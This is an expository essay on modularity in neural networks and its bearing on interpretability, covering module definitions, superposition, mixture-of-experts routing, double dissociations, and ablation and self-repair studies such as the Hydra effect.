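# Modularity in neural networks and its bearing on interpretability and robustness

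## What a module is, and how neural networks are built

A system is modular if it divides into parts, called modules, that each have some independence from the others. Engineers design cars and software this way, and biologists and psychologists have long argued over how modular bodies and minds are. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image classifiers. A network learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, often billions, that nobody chooses by hand. Researchers therefore have to work out after training how the network does the task. This field of study is called interpretability.

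If a network consists of separate parts, can a researcher understand each part alone, and does damage to one part spare the rest? Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, give the usual reason for expecting a yes to both: where functions are disentangled, the impairment of one module does not impair the whole, and critical points of failure are easy to find. Whether this holds depends on what "separate" means, and Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universally agreed definition. The one that they could extract from many fields (an entity that one can break down into sub-entities) fits almost anything. Four stricter tests recur in the philosophy of mind and in biology:

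- A system passes the test of independent disruptability if someone can interfere with the operation of one part while the others go on working.
- It passes the test of one-to-one mapping if exactly one structure carries out each function, and each structure carries out exactly one function.
- A part has informational encapsulation if it does its work without drawing on information held elsewhere in the system, apart from its inputs.
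- A part has independent evolvability if natural selection, or training in the case of a network, can change it without changing the others.

### Thin and thick modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made "module" a standard term in psychology in 1983 with a list of nine features, of which encapsulation comes closest to being essential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). Evolutionary psychologists later argued that the mind is "massively modular", meaning that it consists of specialised mechanisms with little or nothing general-purpose among them. They start from a human ability, conjecture that it solved a problem for our distant ancestors, and infer that natural selection built a mechanism for it. In 2004 the philosophers Woodward and Cowie objected in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* that the meaning of "module" changes in the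 course of this argument. They compared the different tests for being a module and claimed that none of them entails another.

One of Woodward and Cowie's cases is the visual cortex of the macaque monkey, which a well-known map divides into 32 areas with different sensitivities. If an experimenter could disrupt these areas separately, at least to some degree, the test of independent disruptability would count as many as 32 modules. Yet the same map has 197 links between areas, about 40% of all possible pairs, and most of the links run in both directions. Areas this heavily connected are hardly encapsulated. So either encapsulation comes in degrees, and a definition of a module must specify how much is required, or independent disruptability is not a reliable sign of encapsulation. The test of independent evolvability can also give different results from the other tests. Woodward and Cowie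 cite work by Finlay and Darlington, who found that brain structures change in size together across species, each enlarging at its own stable rate relative to the whole brain. Selection may therefore be unable to enlarge one region of cortex alone, even a region whose loss would leave other abilities intact.

These cases are good evidence that the properties do not entail one another, but they do not establish Woodward and Cowie's stronger claim that there is no connection whatsoever between them. Properties that do not imply one another may still tend to occur together because they share a cause. *Allocating structure to function* quotes the psychologists Barrett and Kurzban, who hold that modules are functionally specialised mechanisms that evolved for their effects on fitness, and that they handle only certain kinds of input because of that history. If they are right, evidence of separate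 selection raises the odds of specialisation. The size of the increase is an empirical question, and it could easily differ between brains and trained networks.

Modules can therefore be "thin" or "thick". A thin module has one of the properties, and calling something a thin module sometimes does little more than redescribe an experimental result. A thick module has several or all of the properties. Woodward and Cowie complain that evolutionary psychologists collect evidence for thin modules and then assume thick ones. Their example is the supposed module for detecting cheaters. In the Wason selection task, people must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Cosmides and Tooby found that people reason differently, and in some respects more reliably, when the rule governs a social exchange than when it doesn't. They proposed a cheater-detection module to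 explain this. But the experiment measured only a difference in performance. It provides no evidence of a mechanism that an injury could disable without damaging other abilities, that works without using the rest of what a person knows, or that had its own history of selection.

It is easy to make the same mistake with a neural network. If a researcher deletes a group of neurons and the network gets worse at French but not at English, that is evidence that its French can be disrupted independently of its English. It doesn't show whether those neurons rely on information from the parts that handle English, or whether further training could change the French alone.

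### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The multipliers are called weights, and training consists mostly of adjusting them. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs and pass their outputs to the next layer.

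For any input, the outputs of a layer's neurons form a list of numbers called the activation vector. If the layer has d neurons, this vector is a point in a d-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space, but a network can also store a quantity along a slanted direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. A set of such directions spans a subspace, which may involve every neuron in the layer.

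Two quantities can be fully separable by subspace even when they can't be separated by neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons that carry two quantities, A and B. The first neuron outputs A + B and the second outputs A − B, so if A is 3 and B is 2, the activation vector is (5, 1). A later layer can recover A as half the sum of the two outputs and B as half their difference. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the vector to (0, 1), and the later layer then computes A as 0.5 and B as −0.5, which are both wrong. Subtracting instead the part of the original vector that lies along the direction (1, 1), which is (3, 3), leaves (2, −2). The later layer then computes A as 0 and B as 2, so A has been removed and B is unchanged.

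Both interventions are ablations. Ablating part of a network means removing it, or replacing its activity with something uninformative, to see what the network can no longer do. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ablate subspaces. They apply a learned change of coordinates to the activation vector so that each of two functions has its own block of coordinates, set one block to zero, and transform back. They also keep a third block for everything that belongs to neither function, since a layer always carries other information.

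Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward sublayer, an ordinary pair of neural layers, processes each token's vector by itself. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after n blocks the vector is

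x_n = x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_n + m_n,

where x_0 is the token's starting vector, and a_i and m_i are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers in block i. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because all layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention sublayer, often deals with only 64 or 128 of them at a time, so two heads can use entirely separate subspaces and never interact.

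Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and a module in the stream, if there is one, is more likely to be a subspace than a coordinate. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one feed-forward sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a model of 50 blocks, the earlier sublayers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Ablating a sublayer only requires leaving its output out of the sum that forms the stream, but every later sublayer then works on an altered vector, and the damage can spread.

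### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are an obvious obstacle to finding modules, because to delete one is to interfere with several functions at once. The leading explanation for them is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this text is in French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions,

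h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d,

where f_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its direction in a space of m dimensions, with m smaller than d. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another in such a space, so some of the feature directions must overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* has an example with three colours and two neurons. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows at equal angles in a plane. If only green is present, at strength 1, a readout along the green direction gives 1, and readouts along red and blue each give −1/2. A ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, which leaves the correct answer. If red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads as 1/2 because they partly cancel each other, an effect called interference. Interference causes little error overall when features are sparse,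 meaning that each is absent from most inputs and two seldom occur together.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The two-neuron layer that carried A + B and A − B had polysemantic neurons but no superposition, since it held two quantities in two dimensions, at right angles to each other. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap of feature directions rather than by the behaviour of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, classes superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Neither polysemanticity nor superposition settles whether a network is modular. Saha and colleagues note that superposition concerns how features share space, whereas modularity in their sense is causal, and depends on whether an intervention can disrupt one computation and spare another.

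### The mixture-of-experts layer

A dense network uses all its parameters for every input. (The parameters are the adjustable numbers, chiefly the weights.) A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some of its feed-forward sublayers with a set of parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The word "expert" does not imply expertise in a subject. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard calculation for a layer with E experts:

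1. The router, a learned matrix W_r, turns the token's vector x into one score per expert: h = W_r x.
2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: g_i = exp(h_i) / (exp(h_1) + … + exp(h_E)).
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and skips the others.
4. Each of the k experts processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight: y = Σ g_i E_i(x), where the sum runs over the chosen experts only.

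For example, a layer with four experts and k = 2 might give one token the scores 1, −1, 2 and 0. The softmax weights are then about 0.24, 0.03, 0.64 and 0.09, so the layer picks experts 3 and 1 and does not run experts 2 and 4 on this token. If expert 3 outputs (4, 0) and expert 1 outputs (0, 2), the layer outputs 0.64 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 2), or about (2.6, 0.5). Some models first rescale the weights of the chosen experts to sum to one, a variant that *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) describes. The weights then become about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output becomes about (2.9, 0.5).

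A researcher can ablate expert 3 in this example in two ways. Setting its output to zero removes its contribution from the layer. Barring the router from choosing it also removes that contribution, but the router then selects expert 4 alongside expert 1, which adds a contribution the layer would not otherwise have had. Whether an expert looks indispensable or replaceable could therefore depend on the method used.

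Without intervention, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty, called a load-balancing loss, to the main training objective. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes a simple version that multiplies the fraction of tokens sent to each expert by the router's average probability for that expert, then sums the products. A coefficient α sets the penalty's weight. With four experts and k = 2, perfectly even use sends half of the tokens to each expert at an average probability of 0.25, so the sum is 0.5. If two experts take every token at a probability of 0.5 each, the sum is 1, and the penalty doubles. If α is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its primary task. The penalty depends only on how much work each expert gets, so it does not reward an expert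 for handling one coherent subject.

Some newer models balance the load differently. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) uses a DeepSeek-style layer in which each expert has an adjustable bias. The layer uses this bias to select experts but not to mix their outputs. It also has a shared expert that processes every token, so the whole model depends on that expert by design.

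Three open models come up often in research on MoE. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives their dimensions:

| Model | MoE layers' experts | Experts per token (k) | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 20.3 billion | 3.6 billion |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |

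The active share thus runs from about 18% to 28%. Lasy and colleagues cite designs that go as low as 2%.

### Structure, function and specialisation

An MoE layer is structurally modular, meaning that its connections divide it into modules. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) calls a system modular if it consists of subsystems whose elements are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the elements of other subsystems. The experts in a layer meet this definition by construction, since no connection runs directly from one to another and their outputs are combined only in the weighted sum. A network is functionally modular if different tasks causally depend on different parts of it, however those parts are connected. An MoE layer's wiring doesn't guarantee this, because a router could spread the tokens of every task over all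 the experts.

Béna and Goodman tested the link between modular wiring and specialised function in small networks. They built each network from two groups of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside each group and sparse ones between them, and gave each group its own image of a handwritten digit. Even when the wiring was very modular by the standard measure, the groups specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose sharply only when the researchers cut nearly all the connections between the groups. The results show that clustered wiring doesn't guarantee that groups will specialise, though the networks are far too small to show how often wiring and function diverge in a language model.

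Specialisation is a weaker property than functional modularity. A part is specialised if it responds more strongly to one thing than to others, but it is a functional module only if the rest of the system can do without it. For example, the cortical area MT is known as the brain's motion detector, yet Woodward and Cowie cite evidence that it also contributes to depth perception. Saha and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in an artificial network trained on eleven tasks from cognitive psychology. For two tasks with no computational requirements in common, 30% of the neurons counted as specialised for one or the other. Ablating the neurons that preferred one task harmed the other task so much that no selective effect remained. A neuron can be most active during one task and still carry a signal that another task needs, and recording its activity does not reveal that dependence.

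## Independent disruptability: impairing one function and sparing another

The test of independent disruptability relies on interventions such as disabling a neuron to see whether a task depends on it. Interventionism, a theory of causation, contains a closely related condition. Comparing the two helps clarify what it means for the other parts of a system to keep working.

### Intervening on one mechanism at a time

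Interventionists hold that X causes Y if changing X would change Y while other relevant things stay fixed. An experiment can establish this only if changing X does not also alter how the rest of the system works. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) tied this independence to the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects.

Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, illustrates the condition with a mousetrap. The positions of the catch and the holding bar (X_1 and X_2) determine where the hammer starts (Y). The hammer's starting position and the strength of the spring (S) determine how hard it strikes (Z):

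Y = aX_1 + bX_2 + U

Z = cY + dS + V

U and V stand for omitted causes. Someone who pulls the hammer back by hand overrides the first equation but not the second. The force of the blow changes, but it still depends on the hammer and the spring in the same way. In 2008, Woodward defined a system as modular if each equation holds over some range of changes to its causes, and if one can override each effect without disturbing the other equations.

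Every artificial neural network meets the condition for interventionist modularity. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer as a causal model in which each activation is a variable and the weights determine how it depends on earlier ones. Overwriting an activation replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Interventionist modularity therefore can't distinguish a network with separable functions from one without them. Independent disruptability also requires the network to keep performing its other tasks when one function is impaired.

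The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that all causal systems are modular, even in the interventionist sense. One example in her paper *Modularity* (2001) is a toaster whose lever both moves the bread rack and breaks the electrical circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact. Hausman defends modularity by arguing that two effects of one cause still differ in their supporting conditions, such as the bolt. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what defines the toaster's design, rather than a cause operating within it. She calls modular systems "epistemically convenient" because they make experiments easy, and suspects that the belief that all systems are modular is wishful thinking. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded that her criticism had exposed gaps in their argument,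 and reformulated it.

Her objection hardly applies to a network's individual activations, since a researcher can set any of them to any value. It matters more for functions, because if a network uses the same weights for two tasks, it may be impossible to stop one without affecting the other, just as it is impossible to move only the rack. Researchers have to test by experiment whether they can stop one task alone, and the usual evidence is a double dissociation.

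### The inference from double dissociation

In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, and another lesion does the reverse. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a classic example from reading. The patient KT could read every regular word and every made-up word in a test, but only 47% of words with irregular spelling. The patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have one module that stores whole words and another that applies spelling rules.

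Spelled out, the argument has five premises and two conclusions:

1. Damage to one brain impaired A and spared B.
2. Damage to another brain impaired B and spared A.
3. *Universality:* both brains had the same architecture before the damage.
4. *Subtraction:* the damage only removed modules or connections between them, and no significant reorganisation followed.
5. *Gating:* the researcher knows which losses are enough to stop a task, for example whether one broken connection will do it or all of them must go.
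6. So A needs something that B does not need, and B needs something that A does not need.
7. So separate modules carry out A and B.

Woodward and Cowie question the assumptions of universality, subtraction and gating. Children with a genetic disorder or an early brain injury, for example, develop compensating strategies, and their brains reorganise substantially. Even if every premise is true, only conclusion 6 follows, and it is compatible with A and B sharing most of their machinery. To infer separate modules from it, a researcher has to assume that each capacity has its own module, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

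Researchers want a *double* dissociation because a single one could arise when two functions share a part and one demands more of it. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses the example of an injured knee, which may prevent someone from running but not from walking because running demands more of the knee.

Some double dissociations have a similar explanation, which Bullinaria calls a resource artefact. Suppose tasks A and B depend on the same resource. Mild damage lowers performance on A to 60% and on B to 95%, while severe damage lowers A to 50% and B to 20%. Performance is worse on A after mild damage and on B after severe damage, which looks like a double dissociation. But the mildly damaged system does better on both tasks, as one would expect if it simply has more of the resource left. To rule this out, a researcher also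 has to compare the two lesions' effects on each task. The lesion that is supposed to be specific to A must lower performance on A more than the other lesion does, and the other lesion must lower performance on B more.

### Overlapping parts

A double dissociation that passes this check can still come from a system with no internal boundary. For example, in a row of ten units, task A might use units 1 to 7 and task B units 4 to 10. Removing units 1 to 3 stops only A, and removing units 8 to 10 stops only B, yet the tasks share units 4 to 7, more than half of what each uses. Bullinaria cites a list by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of non-modular systems that can produce dissociations when damaged, which includes systems with overlapping processing regions.

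More lesions help, but how much depends on the gating assumption. The table shows the result of removing each run of three neighbouring units from three systems. The first two have the overlap just described. In one, a task fails if it loses any of its units, and in the other, only if it loses three. In the third system, the tasks use separate halves, with A using units 1 to 5 and B using units 6 to 10, and a task fails if it loses any of its units.

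| Units removed | Overlap, any loss is fatal | Overlap, three losses are fatal | Separate halves, any loss is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A fails | A fails | A fails |
| 2–4 | both fail | A fails | A fails |
| 3–5 | both fail | A fails | A fails |
| 4–6 | both fail | both fail | both fail |
| 5–7 | both fail | both fail | both fail |
| 6–8 | both fail | B fails | B fails |
| 7–9 | both fail | B fails | B fails |
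| 8–10 | B fails | B fails | B fails |

If a task fails whenever it loses any of its units, the full series of lesions reveals the overlap, since six of the eight lesions stop both tasks. But if the overlapping system has a little spare capacity, these lesions can't distinguish it from the system with separate halves. Removing single units would distinguish them, because any single loss would stop one task in the system with separate halves but neither task in the overlapping system. However, someone who saw no effect from single lesions might easily conclude that the units were unimportant.

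### Lesions in reading networks

The network in psychologist David Plaut's 1995 paper "Double dissociation without modularity" became the standard counterexample to inferring modularity from a double dissociation. Some patients read abstract words better than concrete ones, and others do the reverse. According to Bullinaria, one patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another read 13% and 67%. Plaut's network learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, and the meanings to their sounds. It had 98 units for features of meaning, and "clean-up" units that moved a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Cutting connections from the spelling units to the next layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

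No part of the network handled only one kind of word. The concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up units, while the abstract words relied more on the direct route from spelling. Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the only dispute is whether to call the two damaged places modules. The two places differ in function, as conclusion 6 requires. But a psychologist who inferred separate modules for abstract and concrete words would have been wrong about how this network works.

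The inference would face a more serious problem if damage to a single place could produce both deficits. Malharin and colleagues report that this happened in Plaut's network, and they looked for it in a simpler one with only units for spelling, units for meaning, and two sets of connections. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the opposite pattern. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced deficits in only one direction, for concrete words.

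The copies that showed the opposite pattern may reflect chance more than structure. Malharin and colleagues counted a network as impaired on one kind of word if it did worse on that kind than on the other, so a small difference was enough. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a single-mechanism network whose apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. With enough random lesions, a few will impair one function unusually badly and a few will impair the other. Small networks are especially prone to this. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units (units between input and output). In the smaller networks, the contributions to an output unit partly cancelled out, and a single connection often contributed more than the total, so removing it could change the answer. In earlier work with Nick Chater, he had found that such double dissociations disappeared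 in larger networks, leaving only single dissociations in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones.

Size alone does not rule out misleading double dissociations, though. Bullinaria also describes how global damage to a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity both protect an item, but to different degrees. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case alongside other evidence.

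### Lesions in a microprocessor

The choice of tasks can mislead even when the system has modules and the lesions are perfect. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the 3,510-transistor chip from an early Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It has registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and circuits that fetch and decode instructions. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

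Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three. At most 385 transistors remain, and some of these were necessary for just one game. Each transistor on the chip helps to perform some simple operation, such as adding two bits, and some games need an operation that others happen not to use. No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do. Jonas and Kording expect that the results would not generalise to other games.

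The chip's real modules are not specific to any game, so sorting transistors by game produces groups that don't match them. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesioning would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation. The same problem could arise when ablating parts of a language model and testing it on French and arithmetic, because both tasks combine many operations. A part whose removal impairs arithmetic but not French might perform a much narrower operation than arithmetic, or one that also matters for an untested task.

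### What changes when the patient is a network

Lesioning artificial networks avoids some of the problems with brain lesions. A researcher can copy a network exactly and damage each copy differently, so all the copies have the same organisation before the damage. Researchers must still assume this universality when they generalise to a separately trained network. They can choose exactly which weights or activations to damage, and anyone with the network can repeat the lesion. After the damage, the remaining weights stay fixed unless someone resumes training.

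But even when the weights are fixed, ablating a component can do more than subtract its contribution, because later layers receive a different input and may compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's preferred next token, which is the score the model gives that token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond to the change.

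On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effect of every later layer again. When they ablated layer 18, for example, the attention sublayer of layer 20 contributed much more than before. Later feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. For ablations of layer 23, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the later layers' response. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 1 to the logit would lower the logit by only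 about 0.3.

When an ablation leaves a task intact, the task may not use the ablated part, or other parts may be compensating for its loss. Some earlier researchers suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

### How much of the repair is new activity

Two studies from late 2026 separate the components of self-repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads retrieve the right name, and others, called copy-suppression heads, reduce its logit. Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads and measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Their accounting is

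H = D − R − B − N,

where H is the harm to that preference and D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. R is the amount by which the suppression weakens, B is the net change in all the other components, and N is the effect of the model's final rescaling of the residual stream. In the model GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of it and the other components supplied 0.51, so rescaling accounts for about 0.14.

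Repair was much weaker in large models than in small ones. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the same direct loss, 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it and ended about 0.05 logits above its normal score. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, still lost 0.38 logits. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the retrieval heads were useless in the small model and important in the large one, although the direct loss was the same. The result also suggests that the 70% figure from McGrath and colleagues does not apply to every model and task, especially since they ablated whole layers and Gupta and colleagues ablated selected sets of heads.

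Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "repair" is the wrong word, because nothing new switches on after an ablation. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and varied the strength λ of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution E of other parts later in the network. If these parts were backups that wait for a failure, E should stay flat until the signal becomes weak and then rise. Instead it followed a straight line,

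E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is absent (λ = 0), and γ is the slope, or the change in its contribution per unit of λ. Of 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the parts with negative slopes counterweights. A counterweight always opposes the signal, so removing the signal reduces that opposition. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

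This is good evidence against a switch in these particular parts, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, since Ahmad and colleagues selected parts that write words for truth or falsehood, and the straight line held only between λ = −1 and 1. It is also compatible with the large share of repair that Gupta and colleagues attribute to other components, because a component that always contributes a little more when the signal is a little weaker would count as a counterweight too. Training can change how much a model compensates. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the self-repair for one attention head grew steadily as a model trained further on sentences like the one about Mary and John, until its behaviour shifted abruptly.

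### The parallel with gene knockouts

Biologists have faced a similar puzzle. To find out what a gene does, they knock it out in mice and look for a change. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell pointed out in 2008 that in up to 30% of cases they find little or none. Sometimes a spare copy of the gene takes over, which is only a minor problem because an experimenter can knock out both copies. But Mitchell argued that in other cases the network of genes reorganises, so that the remaining genes interact differently. If so, intervening on one gene changes other causal relationships, and the system violates Woodward's condition of modularity. She concluded that such systems call for new concepts of causation.

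Boone gives two replies. One is that an effect may seem to be missing only because nobody has looked for it. The German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice and found previously unknown abnormalities in 95% of them. Mice without the MC5-R gene seemed normal in many tests, until researchers made them swim for an unrelated experiment and noticed that they stayed wet longer than normal mice, with coats that held nearly twice as much water.

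The other reply is that robustness often comes from feedback, which takes time. A spider that loses a leg walks badly before it adapts, so an observer can see what the leg contributed. This reply does not apply to the Hydra effect, where information flows only forwards and the compensation occurs within a single pass through the network. There is no interval in which to observe the uncompensated damage, so researchers have to create one by holding the later layers at their normal values, which is how they measure a direct effect.

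The Hydra effect is still consistent with Woodward's condition, because every later layer computes the same function as before on a changed input. Mitchell's worry applies instead to independent disruptability in the functional sense. If layer 20 contributes more to the task when layer 18 is missing, then its contribution depends on layer 18, and lesioning either layer cannot isolate that layer's contribution from the other's.

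### Zero, mean and replacement ablation

Researchers mostly ablate a part in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the average over many inputs. Replacement ablation, also called resample ablation, uses the output that the part had on a different input. The strength scale of Ahmad and colleagues makes it possible to compare them. If a neuron has the value a on a true statement and a′ on its false counterpart, then setting it to v corresponds to the strength

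λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and its average over a large dataset is 5. Then m is 4. Zero ablation gives λ = −2, a stronger disturbance than swapping in the value for the opposite answer. Mean ablation gives λ = 0.5, so half of the signal survives. Replacement gives λ = −1 if the other input produces the value 2, and λ = 1, meaning no change, if it produces 6. The same neuron can therefore look crucial, moderately useful or irrelevant depending on the ablation.

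These differences can cause errors in either direction in a test of independent disruptability. Later layers may rely on a constant part of a neuron's output that carries no information about either task. Zero ablation removes this constant, so it may harm task B even if B never uses the signal that the neuron carries for A. Replacement can make a part look dispensable when it isn't. For example, if a test of whether a group of neurons is necessary for French replaces their activity on one French sentence with their activity on another, the neurons will still carry the same information about the language itself. Replacement is also noisy, which is why McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

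### What a lesion study has to report

Researchers have since reported double dissociations in language models and in recurrent networks, but how strong the evidence is depends on the details of each study. A study needs to make lesions in both directions and report scores on both tasks after each one, since otherwise a reader can't rule out a resource artefact. It also needs to describe the ablation method and preferably report the direct effects, because a task may be spared only because the rest of the network compensated for the lesion.

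The harm a lesion does to other functions matters as much as the harm it does to its target. A lesion that lowers French scores from 90% to 40% and English scores from 90% to 85% is more selective than one that lowers them to 40% and 60%, though both hurt French more. Testing more tasks also helps. If Jonas and Kording had run only *Donkey Kong*, they could not have distinguished the transistors that every game needs from those that only one game needs.

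Ablating other parts as a control shows whether a deficit depends on which part was removed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated attention heads that seemed to help two small language models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, then ablated other heads for comparison. Ablating the chosen heads hurt performance more on average, but in the larger model, with 410 million parameters, the difference was small, and it vanished in the layer that performed best. A single comparison could still reflect luck. Ablating many random sets of heads of the same size would show how often chance produces an equally selective deficit.

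"The same size" also needs a definition. Ten heads in one model may contribute far more to a task than ten heads in another, so Gupta and colleagues compared their models at an equal direct loss instead of an equal number of heads. Within one network, it is safest to increase the damage step by step and report the whole curve for each task. In the ten-unit example, lesions of one unit could distinguish overlapping parts with spare capacity from separate halves, but lesions of three units could not.

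## One-to-one mapping between function and structure

One-to-one mapping requires a single structure for each function and a single function for each structure. A double dissociation is not enough to establish this. The philosopher Peter Carruthers assumes that minds have such a mapping. In a passage that Woodward and Cowie quote, he argues that distinct functions in biology generally have distinct mechanisms, so estimating how many objects are in view, predicting the effects of a collision and reasoning about another person's thoughts should each have its own learning mechanism. He thinks natural selection usually works by "bolting on" special-purpose parts to existing ones.

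Evolutionary psychologists can't easily give up the assumption of a one-to-one mapping, because they infer mechanisms from functions. If one mechanism could serve several functions, or one function could need several mechanisms, knowing the function would leave open many hypotheses about the mechanism.

### Reused parts and nested functions

Woodward and Cowie reply that selection mostly adapts old parts to new tasks. Feathers first evolved to regulate heat and later served for flight and mating displays. The Hox genes that control the development of a chicken's legs also control the development of its wings. Similarly, if the mental process that identifies objects also generates information about depth, selection may favour it for both functions, which would then share one mechanism.

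Their other objection is that the one-to-one assumption doesn't determine how to count functions, which can be nested and shared. Estimating the number of objects involves telling them apart, which involves perceiving depth and edges, which involves perceiving boundaries of brightness and colour. Depth perception also contributes to detecting motion. Estimating numbers could therefore count as one function with one module or as several functions with several modules. A theorist could stipulate that whatever performs a function is its module, but then the claim that the mind consists of modules would be trivial.

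Carruthers's later definition is more permissive. In 2006 he allowed that the neural structures behind a module are sometimes "spatially dispersed" (quoted in *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate*). The article also points out that defining modules by functional specialisation does not specify how many functions a mechanism can have before it stops being specialised.

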